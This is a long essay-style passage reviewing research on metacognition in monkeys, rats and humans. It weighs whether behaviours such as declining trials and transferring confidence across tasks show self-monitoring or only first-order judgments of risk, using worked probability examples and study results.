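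Subias and colleagues cite this work as one of the generalization tests that confirm that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories. The first memory test supports that conclusion, but the perceptual results are much less decisive.

Brown also compared chosen and forced tests. On the size task, the monkeys were more accurate overall on the tests they chose, because they chose more of the easy ones. Within a difficulty level, choosing made no detectable difference to accuracy (*p* = 0.79). If a monkey could sense that a particular comparison had gone badly, it should have done better on the level-3 trials it accepted than on those it was forced to take. Brown suggests that there was little variation within a level to detect, and that the level itself was a much more obvious cue. Even if that is right, the training results provide no evidence of a private cue. On the transfer tests,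 the overall advantage for chosen tests was significant only for rotation.

### Why the transfer improved

If the monkeys had been monitoring their own uncertainty from the start, they should have done better on brightness. The simplest version of the 2008 model also predicts success there, so the weak result is a problem for both explanations. Either can be adjusted to account for the high rate of declining. The monkeys may have doubted themselves more on a task they knew less well. In the model, the answers may have been weaker on the newer task. Halving their strength in the numerical example above would make declining the strongest response on almost all trials, including most easy ones.

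The later improvement may have had little to do with what the monkeys were monitoring. They had more practice with the decline option by then, and they may have been less startled to see it in a new place. Brown also changed the procedure for a monkey that had declined every arc-length trial, by varying the number of touches the monkey needed to collect the sure reward. Every monkey did the tasks in the same order, so the design can't separate the effects of practice from those of differences between the tasks.

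Brown's more interesting suggestion is that the monkeys switched from using the stimuli as their cue for declining to using their own uncertainty. Varied training would have weakened the link between declining and any particular display and strengthened its link to uncertainty, which was common to all the tasks.

But varied training could also have taught a broader public rule. A monkey that began with "decline when the circles are this size" might have ended with "decline when the shapes look alike" or "decline when I hesitate". Those rules also hold across tasks and become more useful as the displays change. Monkeys could plausibly rely on such a rule, since Ferrigno et al. (2019) found that their confidence judgments depend partly on salient perceptual features, which can mislead them. Under both explanations, we would expect transfer to be weak at first and better later, so we can't use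 the improvement to decide between them.

The memory tests are more useful for ruling out learned responses to stimuli. Since the display never changed, a rule like "decline when the shapes look alike" would not have helped the monkeys, but using their own hesitation as a cue could have. Moving the choice to before the test removed that cue, because there were no pictures to hesitate between, and the standardised gap fell from 2.9 to 1.0. This is what one would expect if the monkeys had relied partly on hesitation, or on competition between the responses. Brown gives two other explanations for the drop: the monkeys were used to choosing while they could see the test, and seeing the pictures may have helped them judge how familiar each one was.

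The length of the delay is harder to exclude as a cue. The perceptual tasks could not have taught the monkeys about it, but the monkeys practised the memory task for at least 20 sessions before they could decline, and could have learned then that long delays often ended without food. Before they had to choose ahead of the test, they also practised declining on the same memory task until they reached the 30-point gap between the shortest and longest delays. So the test without hesitation came after the monkeys had been rewarded for using the delay, or something correlated with it.

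A stricter version would keep the delay at, say, 12 seconds on every trial and offer the choice before the pictures appear, so that neither the delay nor the display would indicate which trials were hard. If the monkeys were still more accurate on the tests they chose than on forced ones, a rule about delays or similar shapes could not explain the difference. They might be detecting the strength of the memory itself or responding to how alert they felt, which would affect performance on almost any task. Hampton raises the possibility of alertness for choices made before a test.

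## A shared confidence scale that any decision can use

Transfer rules out other explanations of an animal's behaviour. We also have reason to expect self-evaluation to transfer, because some decisions require comparing confidence across tasks. A student with five minutes left in an exam may have to choose between rechecking a sum and rechecking a date. To choose well, she has to know which answer is more likely to be wrong, so she needs to put how untidy the sum felt and how unfamiliar the date felt on the same scale.

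With a single confidence scale, she needs one conversion for each kind of question. If she instead learned a separate exchange rate for every pair of kinds, twenty kinds would need 190 rates, and a twenty-first would need twenty more. Any rule she already has for the shared scale, such as "recheck anything below 70%", applies to a new kind of question as soon as she can convert her feelings about it to that scale.

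*Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition* (de Gardelle, Le Corre and Mamassian, 2016) makes a similar argument from decision theory. Someone choosing between two options has to weigh how good each outcome would be against how likely it is, so she needs a common scale for value and another for probability. Researchers have studied the scale for value at length but have rarely tested whether people have one for probability.

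### Why raw evidence does not carry over

Suppose an observer has to decide which of two equally likely categories produced a signal. Signals from one category average +1, signals from the other average −1, and both vary with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$. The observer receives a number $x$ and answers "plus" if it is positive. By Bayes' theorem, the log odds that the signal came from the plus category are

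$$\ln\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2s^2} = \frac{2x}{s^2}.$$

When $x = 1$, this gives a confidence of 0.88 if $s = 1$ and 0.62 if $s = 2$. The evidence is the same in both cases, but the minus category produces it more often on the noisier task.

Suppose the observer can now decline trials, and the payoffs make declining worthwhile when the chance of being right is below 0.75. If $s = 1$, confidence reaches 0.75 when $x$ is 0.55 away from zero, so the observer could do perfectly well by learning to decline whenever $x$ is closer to zero than that. If $s = 2$, the right cut-off is 2.2. The table shows what happens when the observer moves from the quieter task to the noisier one.

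| Task | Rule for declining | Trials declined | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 1$ | $x$ within 0.55 of zero (confidence below 0.75) | 27% | 92% |
| $s = 2$ | $x$ within 0.55 of zero | 19% | 73% |
| $s = 2$ | confidence below 0.75 | 67% | 83% |

Suppose an observer declines trials when the evidence is too close to zero. If it keeps the same cut-off on a harder task, it declines fewer trials, because the extra noise pushes more signals away from zero. An observer that instead declines trials when its probability of being correct is too low can use the same cut-off on both tasks.

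However, many transfer tests would not detect this difference. Within each task, the raw evidence and the probability rank the trials in the same order, so they have the same AUC. Brown's monkeys passed if they declined hard trials of the new task more often than easy ones, and an animal could do that without a shared scale.

The conversion also requires the observer to know $s$. It could estimate $s$ from feedback during practice, but then it would need some practice on each new task before its confidence meant the same thing there as on other tasks. Or the signal might indicate how noisy it is. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, give the example of a group of neurons whose average firing rate represents the length of a line. The variance of the firing across the group shows how far the neurons "agree", and so how reliable the estimate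 is.

Shea and colleagues discuss how people share confidence with each other and leave open whether there is a special format for doing so. One candidate they mention is the signal's strength multiplied by its precision. Precision is $1/s^2$, so in the example this product is $x/s^2$, half the log odds. They also mention the z-score, $x/s$, which people appear to communicate when they make perceptual decisions together.

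The z-score corrects for only part of the difference in noise. Suppose Ann has $s = 1$ and sees $x = 1$, while Bob has $s = 2$ and sees $x = -3$. Their z-scores are 1 and −1.5, so they would go with Bob if they compared z-scores. But the log odds are 2 and −1.5, which makes Ann 88% sure and Bob 82% sure, so they should go with Ann.

### Comparing a sight with a sound

In 2014, de Gardelle and Mamassian tested for a shared scale by asking people to compare their confidence in two answers. On some pairs of trials, participants judged the tilt of one striped patch and how fine the stripes were on another, then chose the judgment they were surer of. They compared a tilt judgment with a fineness judgment as well as they compared two tilt judgments. If each task had its own units of confidence, they should have done worse when the tasks differed.

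The 2016 study replaced the fineness task with a pitch task, in which participants heard two tones and said whether the second was higher or lower. The experimenters analysed data from 20 people, who each did 400 pairs of trials without feedback. The experimenters kept adjusting the difficulty so that participants were right about 80% of the time on both tasks. They measured how much better people discriminated the stimuli on the trials they had picked as the ones they were surer about.

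When people compared two tilt judgments, the gap in tilt sensitivity between surer and less sure trials was 62% of the average, and when they compared tilt with pitch it was 71%. For pitch, the gap was 39% within the task and 30% across tasks. Overall, people did no worse when comparing across the senses. The data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if people compared better within a task, which is moderate support for a shared scale. The method should also work on language models, which can give a percentage for each answer or pick the answer more likely to be right.

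But because the two tasks were equally difficult, the participants may not have needed to convert anything. When accuracy is the same on both tasks, a person can do well by judging whether each decision felt clearer than usual for that task. Comparing an easy task with a hard one, like the tasks with $s = 1$ and $s = 2$, would show whether people can also account for differences between tasks in how reliable a clearer-than-usual decision is.

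Response time is another possible cue, and it can be compared across tasks. De Gardelle and colleagues found that people answered faster when they were surer, even after correcting for stimulus difficulty, and that the size of this effect was almost the same in every condition. A participant could have picked whichever answer came more quickly, and an observer who timed the responses could have done the same.

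Confidence scales don't always match across senses. Fairhurst, Travers and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence is higher in touch than in vision*, had 23 people look at or feel shapes like an upside-down T. The horizontal bar was always 30 mm long. Participants judged whether the vertical bar was longer or shorter, and rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7. Vertical bars seem longer than they are, so the vertical bar felt as long as the horizontal one at about 23 mm and looked as long at about 25 mm.

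At the length where the two bars seem equal, a person is as likely to give one answer as the other. If people used the same confidence scale for both senses, they should have been equally unsure at that point by sight and by touch. Fairhurst and colleagues simulated an ideal observer with twice as much noise in touch as in vision, and its average confidence there was the same for both senses. The participants, however, were more confident in touch when the bars seemed nearly equal, and more confident in sight when one bar was clearly longer.

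Yet their confidence worked well within each sense, with a ratio of meta-d′ to d′ close to 1 for both when measured against the lengths that each person perceived as equal. So people can monitor their judgments about as well as the evidence allows without mapping them onto a common scale. But participants judged the two senses in separate blocks and never had to compare them directly. They may have used a rating of 5 to mean "fairly sure, for touch" and adjusted when the blocks changed.

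West, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Modality independent or modality specific?*, tried to identify the calculation behind the ratings. Eight people sorted striped patches or tones into two categories while the experimenters varied the contrast of the patches and the loudness of the tones. The experimenters then compared three families of models:

- In *unscaled* models, confidence depends only on how far the evidence is from the boundary between the categories, like $x$ alone.
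- In *scaled* models, a faint signal has to be further from the boundary to produce the same confidence, but the adjustment can follow any of several simple rules.
- In *Bayesian* models, confidence depends on a probability, as in the worked example.

Scaled models fitted best for both vision and hearing. Bayesian models fitted relatively poorly, especially on the more complex of two sorting tasks. The version that fitted best overall had separate settings for each sense. This suggests that people correct for noise, as a shared scale requires, but not quite in the way the formula specifies, and that they tune the correction separately for vision and hearing. If so, someone might need experience with a new kind of evidence before her confidence in it became comparable with her confidence in other kinds. However, the sample was only eight people, and some earlier studies of vision favoured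 Bayesian models.

### Shared and separate signals in the brain

Morales, Lau and Fleming (2018) used brain scans to look for a common confidence signal in *Domain-General and Domain-Specific Patterns of Activity Supporting Metacognition in Human Prefrontal Cortex*. They analysed data from 24 people who did two tasks with the same kinds of words and abstract shapes. In one task, people picked the brighter of two items, and in the other they picked the item they had studied earlier. Average accuracy was 77% and 78%. On half the trials, people rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On the other half, they pressed whichever number the computer highlighted, so that the researchers could separate confidence from the act of pressing a button.

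Morales and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish low from high confidence using brain activity on one task, then tested it on the other. It performed above chance in two of the four regions they had chosen in advance. One was on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, and the other was the precuneus, further back. In a region near the front of the right frontal lobe, the classifier performed above chance only on the task it had trained on, where it was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

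It makes sense that a brain would have both kinds of signal, since the student in the exam needs a general measure to compare her doubts and also has to remember which answer each doubt is about. Morales and colleagues suggest that the frontal region may add this kind of context to a general signal. They also allow that the order may be reversed, with the brain first working out confidence for the current task and then passing on a general version.

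The experimenters' classifier transferred between tasks here, but the participants had practised both tasks and never had to use their confidence on a new one. The shared signal also may not be purely about confidence. Some of the shared activity was in areas that respond to reward, perhaps because people enjoy feeling that they got something right, and Morales and colleagues say they can't separate confidence from the expected value of being correct.

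People who monitored their own performance well on one task were not noticeably better at monitoring it on the other. The correlation between their ratios of meta-d′ to d′ on the two tasks was −0.08, but with 24 people, this estimate is imprecise. A second estimate, which accounted for uncertainty in each person's score, was about 0.2, with a range from about −0.4 to 0.8.

Average confidence is more consistent across tasks. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, 181 people did four tasks, and those who were more confident on one tended to be more confident on the others, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.39 for nearly every pair. *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory* reports a similar link between a perception task and a memory task, with accuracy near 72% on both. This consistency could come from a shared confidence scale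 or from habits in using rating scales, such as rarely choosing the top number.

Confidence can also carry over between tasks when it shouldn't. *Confidence Leak* (2015) reports that confidence in a judgment about letters affected confidence in a judgment about colours. The proposed explanation is that people use their recent certainty to predict how good the next signal will be. That would be sensible if they were tired or the light was poor, since both would affect many tasks in a row. This carry-over is harder to explain if confidence is separate for each task.

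The most direct evidence for a common signal comes from rats. Masset, Ott and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior- And Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, recorded from single neurons while rats made choices based on smells or sounds. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, tracked confidence regardless of which sense the rat was using. Their activity also predicted how long the rat would wait for a reward and how it would change its strategy on later choices. Lak, Costa and colleagues, in *Orbitofrontal cortex is required for optimal waiting based on decision confidence*, had already found that rats need this region to time their waiting well, so the region probably does more than reflect confidence.

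Masset and colleagues write that confidence signals must be abstract to support metacognition, meaning that they should arise whatever the source of the information and guide more than one behaviour. This comes close to the constitutive reading, because a signal limited to smells would not meet the requirement. But they don't say that the signal must work on a new task without retraining, so their requirement differs from cross-task transfer.

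A neuron that tracks confidence for both smells and sounds is good evidence that the rat isn't relying on a learned list of bad smells, but much weaker evidence that the rat is evaluating itself. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain in Oslo and a 60% chance of snow in Turin uses one scale for two events, and neither number is about the forecaster. Converting evidence into probabilities makes judgments comparable, but those probabilities are as ambiguous as the cat classifier's 70%.

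### One estimate for several decisions

Masset and colleagues require confidence to guide more than one behaviour. This makes sense because a signal that affects only one response can be described just as well as a tendency to make that response. If I believe that a bridge is weak, I can drive more slowly, take another route, warn other drivers or call an engineer, whereas if I have only learned to brake when I see a certain sign, I can do just one of these things. Someone who judges that her answer is probably wrong similarly has a reason to skip the question, bet less on it, look it up or tell a colleague that she isn't sure.

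Different decisions also call for different confidence cut-offs. Suppose a monkey has a 60% chance of being right. In Brown's task, where a correct answer earned two pellets and declining earned one, it should answer, because answering earns 1.2 pellets on average. With the bets that Kornell and colleagues offered, it should choose the safe icon, which always wins one token, because the risky icon wins 0.6 tokens on average. If it could check the answer before responding in Brown's task, checking could earn it up to 0.8 more pellets on average.

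A general urge to avoid hard trials could not get all three decisions right, because it would produce the same response whenever confidence was the same. Here the monkey should accept one risk and refuse another at the same level of confidence. It can use an estimate of 60% to make each decision once it knows the payoffs. With enough training, a monkey could instead learn a separate habit for each response, so it matters how quickly an animal can put its confidence to a new use, as Kornell and colleagues' monkeys did when they went from placing bets to requesting hints.

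The philosopher Gareth Evans gave a more general reason to expect this sort of flexibility. His *generality constraint*, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), applies to thoughts made up of concepts. Someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is kind must also be able to think that Anna is kind. By the same constraint, if I can think "I'm unsure which line is longer" and can wonder who wrote a letter, I must also be able to think "I'm unsure who wrote the letter". I could then combine that thought with others, such as that I shouldn't bet on anything I'm unsure of.

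Evans's constraint gives the demand for generality a principled basis, but it falls short of the transfer requirement in two ways. It concerns which thoughts a person can have, and someone could think "I'm probably right" about both lines and letters while being very overconfident about letters. It also applies only to conceptual thought. An animal's sense that a trial is going badly might guide its behaviour without being a thought with separable parts, in which case the constraint would not apply.

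Shea and colleagues base their account on a similar distinction. In their view, a metacognitive system must represent some property of a cognitive process, such as its reliability, and use that representation to control cognition. Many animals do this automatically and unconsciously, perhaps through ordinary reinforcement learning. Shea and colleagues call this *system 1 metacognition*. People also have *system 2 metacognition*, which they can put into words. Its special role, on this account, is to help people work together. For example, one hunter can tell another that he has a clear view of the rabbit, and the group can then give his judgment more weight.

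On this account, we should expect explicit metacognition to be usable flexibly, because it has to be available for talking, teaching and planning. Flexible use isn't required of all metacognition, since system 1 metacognition may stay within the process it controls. Shea and colleagues propose a demanding test for flexible use. After some training with bets, the experimenter would reverse the rule, so that pursuing the reward succeeded only after decisions that were probably wrong. An animal whose high confidence automatically triggers reward-seeking should struggle with the reversal, but one that could work out what its confidence meant under the new rule should be able to learn it.

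Carruthers and Williams (2019), in *Comparative Metacognition*, don't accept that controlling another process is enough to make a process metacognitive, because one process can control another without representing it. Attention, for instance, controls perception but isn't considered metacognition. They also explain flexible decisions without appealing to self-evaluation. An animal can picture each option, anticipate what will probably happen and feel better or worse about it. "Choosing the left-hand line will probably end in a timeout" is a thought about an action and its outcome, and it could guide a bet or a search as well as a decision to decline.

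They support this with results from capuchin monkeys. When capuchins had to choose between two answers, they did not use the decline option adaptively, and some researchers concluded that they lacked metacognition. With six answers, they began to decline hard trials. Guessing succeeds half the time with two answers but less than a fifth of the time with six, so the capuchins may simply have needed a stronger reason to avoid the risk. This explanation is also compatible with the view that capuchins monitor themselves, since an animal can know that it is unsure and still think the gamble worthwhile. But the results show how much the use of a decline option depends on the payoffs.

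### Declining a trial and saying that you are unsure

If people use the same self-evaluation for every decision, those who are good at skipping trials they would get wrong should also be good at reporting their confidence. In *Relationships between implicit and explicit uncertainty monitoring and mindreading* (2019), Nicholson, Williams and colleagues tested this in 43 adults, 21 of them autistic. On each of 60 trials, participants had three seconds to click on the longer of two lines or, in another version, the patch with more dots. They won 10p for a right answer, lost 10p for a wrong one, and could skip a trial without penalty by clicking a red arrow.

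The participants then did 60 trials without the arrow. After each answer, they clicked "yes" or "no" to the question "Are you confident?". If they clicked "yes", they won 10p for a right answer and lost 10p for a wrong one. If they clicked "no", they won and lost nothing, just as when they had clicked the arrow.

The trials participants skipped were harder on average than the ones they answered, so as a group they used the arrow sensibly. But Carruthers and Williams, who both worked on the study, describe the correlation between how sensibly people used the arrow and how well their confidence matched their accuracy as nearly zero in both the autistic and non-autistic groups. The autistic participants used the arrow as well as the others did, but their confidence judgments were less accurate. Those judgments were also related to mindreading, the ability to work out what other people think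 and feel, whereas use of the arrow was not. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, a follow-up by Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, found the same difference between autistic and non-autistic children and adolescents.

Nicholson and colleagues conclude that the decline task doesn't measure metacognition. On their account, people skip a trial when both answers seem likely to turn out badly, which they can judge without thinking about their own uncertainty. When people have to say whether they are confident, they use the same ability they use to understand others. If this is right, a monkey that declines hard trials has shown only that it can judge risk. Transfer between decline tasks would not change that, because judgments of risk can be as general as judgments about oneself.

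The other reading is that declining and reporting both involve metacognition but rely on separate abilities. Carruthers and Williams concede that their data can't exclude this, but they see little reason to believe it. They add that anyone who takes this view must give up the idea that the monkeys' ability is a first step towards human self-awareness. On this reading, the flexible-use argument is too demanding, because a person could monitor herself well enough to decline the right trials without being able to report what she was monitoring.

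A true correlation of zero would also be hard to explain with Shea and colleagues' two systems. In their account, explicit confidence draws on information from system 1, and they expect people to have fairly direct access to that information for perceptual decisions. Someone with a good automatic sense of when she is wrong about lines should then have some advantage in reporting it.

The true correlation may not be zero, however, because the payoffs gave participants almost no reason to use the arrow. If the chance of being right is $p$, answering wins $10p - 10(1-p)$ pence on average, which is below zero only when $p$ is below 0.5. On a two-choice task, even a guess has a 50% chance. Unless time was running out, a participant who cared only about money would never have skipped. The autistic participants skipped 6% of trials and the others 13%, or about four and eight trials per person. Anyone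 who never skipped scored zero for adaptive declining, even if she knew which trials were hard and chose to guess.

Scores based on so few trials are unreliable, and unreliable scores can hide a real correlation. The expected correlation between two sets of scores is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the true correlation is 0.6 and the reliabilities are 0.4 for declining and 0.5 for confidence, the expected correlation is 0.27. In a sample of 43, the observed correlation would have to reach about 0.30 to be statistically significant. Noise in the arrow scores could also explain why they were unrelated to mindreading and why the groups didn't differ on them, but not why the autistic participants judged their confidence less accurately.

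The two scores also measured different things. For the arrow score, Nicholson and colleagues compared the difficulty of the trials that people skipped with the difficulty of those they answered, so a participant could score well just by noticing that two lines were similar. For the confidence score, they compared each "yes" or "no" with whether that answer was right. Participants also judged lines in one task and dots in the other. Someone who monitored herself well on lines but poorly on dots would therefore have lowered the correlation, even if she used the same sense of confidence to skip trials and to report her confidence.

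## How a signal can transfer without being about the self

Nicholson and colleagues read the decline task as a measure of how well people judge risk. Their reading comes from a broader view that the philosopher Peter Carruthers set out in 2008. Carruthers and Williams accept that monkeys and many other animals make flexible decisions, whereas sceptics about animal metacognition usually argue that the animals have only learned habits. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, Carruthers agrees with Smith's group that the field has spent too long on explanations from habit. He objects that a decision can be flexible and general without being about the animal's own mind. If so, a monkey could pass every transfer test described so far and still not be metacognitive.

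For a signal to be about the self, Carruthers and Williams don't require the animal to have a concept of thought. Someone who sees a bear as a dark shape in the forest and thinks "that might be dangerous" is thinking about the bear, even if she doesn't know it is one. An animal could likewise represent its own uncertainty without recognizing it as uncertainty. But it would still have to represent it somehow, and monitoring alone doesn't guarantee that. For example, the brain constantly monitors sights and sounds at the edge of attention for relevant things in the world, such as a car or a familiar voice, and nobody calls this metacognition.

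### Foreseeing a bad outcome

Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie worked out the alternative explanation in 2012. Suppose a monkey has to classify a display of dots as sparse or dense, and the display is close to the boundary. On their account, this is what happens:

1. The monkey imagines pressing the "dense" key.
2. Given what it sees and what it knows about the task, it expects that the press will probably lead to a timeout.
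3. The expectation makes pressing "dense" feel unattractive.
4. The same thing happens when it imagines pressing "sparse".
5. Declining leads straight to the next trial, which feels better than either, so the monkey declines.

Here the monkey thinks only about displays, keys and timeouts. Carruthers and Williams call this a first-order appraisal of risk, meaning that it is about the world and not about another mental state. They take the mechanism from research on how people make decisions when they aren't reasoning in words.

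Nothing in the five steps is specific to dots. A monkey that understands a new task well enough to foresee success on easy trials and failure on hard ones can decline the hard ones the first time it gets the option. It could also bet sensibly after answering, since it can imagine the result of each bet. This account therefore explains more than the 2008 model from Smith's group, in which declining competes with the two answers.

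A second task that occupies a monkey's attention disrupts its use of the uncertain response, which fits both the metacognitive account and the risk account. Hampton (2019) takes this as a sign that metacognition uses up cognitive resources. Carruthers points out that imagining one's possible actions takes up working memory, so the risk account predicts the same disruption.

People's explanations of their own choices in these tasks are also weaker evidence about monkeys than they seem. People respond much as macaques do and say they declined because they felt unsure, which suggests that the monkeys felt unsure too. Carruthers and Williams reply that people are so used to explaining behaviour by mental states that they would say this afterwards whether or not they had noticed their uncertainty at the time. Even if they had noticed it, the uncertainty could have made them decline without their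 awareness of it playing any part. This seems right, but people clearly can notice that they are unsure, so the reply leaves open how often that awareness affects what they do.

### Why the capuchins started to decline

The capuchins that began to decline trials when they had six options instead of two were first used as evidence against Carruthers. In one earlier experiment, they classified displays as sparse, middling or dense, and they learned the "middle" response easily. In a matched experiment, the third response let them skip the trial, and they almost never used it. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues argued in *Metacognition is prior* (2009) that declining can't be a first-order skill, because capuchins are good at first-order tasks and still couldn't do it. They made the same argument about pigeons.

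Carruthers and Ritchie suggested in 2012 that capuchins might just be less sensitive to risk than macaques, partly because the two forage differently. The six-option experiment came four years later, so it tested a prediction already in print.

The payoffs show why the number of options matters. Let a correct answer be worth 1, a decline 0, and let a timeout cost $T$. By the same inequality as for Natua, declining is better when the chance of being right is below

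$$\frac{T}{1+T}.$$

A pure guess between two options is right half the time, so declining is better only if $T$ is greater than 1, meaning the monkey dislikes a timeout more than it likes a reward. A pure guess among six is right one time in six, so declining is better if $T$ is greater than 0.2. A capuchin that dislikes a timeout half as much as it likes a reward should therefore guess in the first experiment and decline in the second.

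This is a good answer to Couchman and colleagues. The capuchins must have had whatever ability adaptive declining requires, at least by the time of the later experiment, so we can learn little about that ability from their earlier failure. But the result isn't evidence against self-monitoring either, because a monkey could estimate its chance of being right by thinking about the display or about itself.

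### Two probabilities that are always equal

Suppose a target is on the left or the right of a screen, and I answer "left". My answer is correct if the target is on the left and wrong if it isn't. So, on the same evidence,

$$P(\text{my answer "left" is correct}) = P(\text{the target is on the left}).$$

This is the same ambiguity as the cat classifier's 70%. It causes particular trouble for transfer tests because, on every task that has a right answer, the probability that an answer is correct equals the probability that what it says is true. My answer that a word has two *r*'s is as likely to be correct as the word is to have two *r*'s. So an agent that is good at estimating probabilities about the world already has the number that a perfect self-evaluator would have for each new task. It will decline the same trials and place the same bets, with the same calibration.

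Carruthers and Williams make an informal version of this point about chimpanzees. In a 2015 study by Beran and colleagues, chimpanzees picked the picture that matched one they had seen a few seconds earlier. A reward for a correct answer was available only briefly at a hopper, so it helped to set off before finding out whether the answer was right. The chimpanzees tended to go to the hopper after correct answers and not after mistakes. They seemed to know when they were right, but this only required judging that the picture they had touched was the one shown earlier, which a chimpanzee can do without thinking about its own judgment. The same goes for monkeys that bet on answers they have already given.

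The two probabilities stay equal even when I know something about myself that bears on my answer. Suppose I think a friend said "Tuesday", and then remember that I often mishear things when I'm tired. I should become less confident in my answer and, by the same amount, less confident that the word was "Tuesday". The probabilities also stay equal when my hand slips. If I am 90% sure that the target is on the left and press "right" by accident, I should be only 10% confident in my response, which is also the probability that the target is on the right. The cases differ in how I got to the number, because in the "Tuesday" case I used a fact about myself.

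A defender of the transfer test could reply that converting evidence into a probability always requires such a fact. In the earlier example with Gaussian noise, the log odds were $2x/s^2$, so the observer had to take account of $s$, the amount of noise. If the noise comes from the observer's own ears, then $s$ describes the observer. But the observer doesn't have to represent $s$ separately. It could learn from practice how often a signal of each strength comes from each category, and what it learned would already reflect its own noise. Another observer might estimate $s$ explicitly and also use it to decide when to move closer to the speaker. This second observer has a better claim to be monitoring itself, and would satisfy Shea and colleagues' requirement that a metacognitive system represent the reliability of one of its own processes. Yet the two observers could give identical results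 on a transfer test.

Smith's group also replies that Carruthers relied on the field's oldest experiments. Couchman and colleagues point to later designs, including those with delayed feedback, in which monkeys couldn't learn which stimuli were poorly rewarded. They conclude that these monkeys followed their own understanding of the task rather than first-order cues.

But under the risk account, a monkey only has to know that wrong answers bring timeouts and have some idea of how sparse or dense the display is. He doesn't have to attach a payoff to each display. The monkey that had apparently misplaced the boundary between sparse and dense may have seen both of the levels he declined equally often as borderline. That would be a mistaken belief about the displays, and it would explain his choices as well as "I am unsure" does.

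Couchman and colleagues make a better argument about a mechanism that Carruthers proposed in 2008. Carruthers suggested that some animals have a gatekeeper that, when two plans are nearly equal in strength, stops the animal from acting on the slightly stronger one and makes it look for more information. Couchman and colleagues say that this gatekeeper assesses what first-order cognition has produced, which is what they mean by metacognition.

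An election rule that requires a recount whenever two totals are very close has the same structure as the gatekeeper. The rule responds only to the totals, although the people who wrote it were worried about counting mistakes. Someone who thinks a mechanism is about whatever it exists to deal with will say the gatekeeper is about error. Carruthers and Williams would say it responds to two plans and represents neither. But the gatekeeper could compare any pair of plans, so both sides should expect it to transfer across tasks.

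### An agent that declines when it is slow

An agent can also pass a transfer test without estimating any probabilities. Agent C's only rule is to decline if it hasn't chosen an answer within a second. It learned this rule on the circle task, where slow trials tended to earn fewer pellets. Its success rates match those of agents A and B. The times in the table are invented.

| Difficulty level | Circles and squares | A slower task | A much slower task |
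|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 s | 0.7 s | 1.1 s |
| 2 | 0.6 s | 0.8 s | 1.2 s |
| 3 | 0.7 s | 0.9 s | 1.3 s |
| 4 | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 1.3 s | 1.5 s | 1.9 s |
| Levels declined | 5 | 4 and 5 | all |
| Pellets per trial | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

When C moves from circles to squares, it does exactly as well as B, starting with the first trial. On the slower task it declines slightly too often, but it still declines the hardest trials and answers the easiest, so it would pass. It fails only on the much slower task, where it declines everything, as two of Brown's monkeys did on the brightness task. It could avoid this by practising the task first and then declining only when it was slower than usual for that task.

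In real animals, choice times also vary between trials of the same difficulty, and slow choices are more often wrong. An agent like C would therefore be more accurate on the tests it chose to take than on forced ones, even within a difficulty level. An observer who timed C's choices could predict its success as well as C did, so this difference in accuracy would not show that C had a private cue, though it would normally count as a good sign of one.

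The argument for transfer rests on the assumption that a confidence signal depends either on the old stimuli or on the subject's uncertainty. C's signal doesn't depend directly on either. This is why Hampton still counted response time as a possible cue in Kornell and colleagues' betting experiment. Slow answers probably go with hard trials in memory tasks as much as in perceptual ones, so the monkeys could have used response time to transfer their bets. The change of task is therefore no evidence against C.

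One way to detect C is to look for trials on which speed doesn't match accuracy. Hampton found a possible example in a 1998 study by Smith and colleagues. Two monkeys, Abel and Baker, saw four shapes one after another and could then either say whether a test shape had been among them or decline to answer. Both remembered the first and last shapes best. They declined more often when the test shape came from the middle of the list, and most often when it hadn't been on the list. This made sense for Abel, who did badly when the shape hadn't been on the list, but Baker did well on those trials, so he was skipping questions he could have answered.

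Hampton suggested checking how long Baker took to respond. If Baker was slow to recognise that a shape was new, even though he was usually right, he may have been declining because he was slow. An experimenter could also create trials where speed and accuracy don't match, for instance by including a tempting wrong answer that animals choose quickly. C would answer those trials confidently, whereas an animal with an accurate sense of its chances should decline many of them.

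### Choosing before the test appears

A more reliable way to exclude C is to make the animal decide before it sees the test, when it has no test to hesitate over. Hampton did this with monkeys in 2001. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose between taking a memory test and declining it for a guaranteed but less attractive reward. On some trials it had to take the test. The experiment used new pictures every day and began with a delay long enough that the monkeys were right only some of the time.

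The monkeys were more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they had to take. They also declined more often when Hampton lengthened the delay. When he left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined the great majority of tests.

The accuracy advantage is the strongest evidence, because neither the pictures nor the monkey's hesitation at the test can explain it. The trials without a picture are weaker evidence because any observer could notice that the picture was missing, although the monkeys had no chance to learn about this in advance. These trials still count somewhat against the idea that the monkeys were sensing how alert they were. As Hampton notes, alertness could explain the result only if seeing a picture were what makes a monkey alert.

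Other experiments have tested whether animals seek information when they need it. In one, a monkey faced several opaque tubes, one of which contained food. If it had watched the experimenter hide the food, it usually reached for the right tube at once. If it hadn't, it usually bent down and looked through the tubes first. The monkey may have looked because it knew that it didn't know where the food was, or a monkey that has seen the food may simply be too eager to grab it to look first.

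Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, tested that explanation along with several others. They used a computer task in which monkeys could either take a memory test straight away or see the answer again first. One of the seven hypotheses was that the monkeys monitored their memory. The other six were that they relied on:

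- cues from their own behaviour, such as hesitation;
- a habit learned by rote;
- surprise when a trial didn't go as expected;
- competition between responses, as with the eager monkey;
- a general habit of searching;
- their posture, as when an animal keeps its body turned towards the answer while it waits.

The experiments did not support any of those six. The monkeys asked to see the answer when their memory was poor, whether by chance or because the experimenters had made the test harder to remember. There was also limited evidence that they relied on how easily a memory came to mind. Basile and colleagues concluded that the strength of a memory can guide a monkey's search for information, and considered this consistent with introspection.

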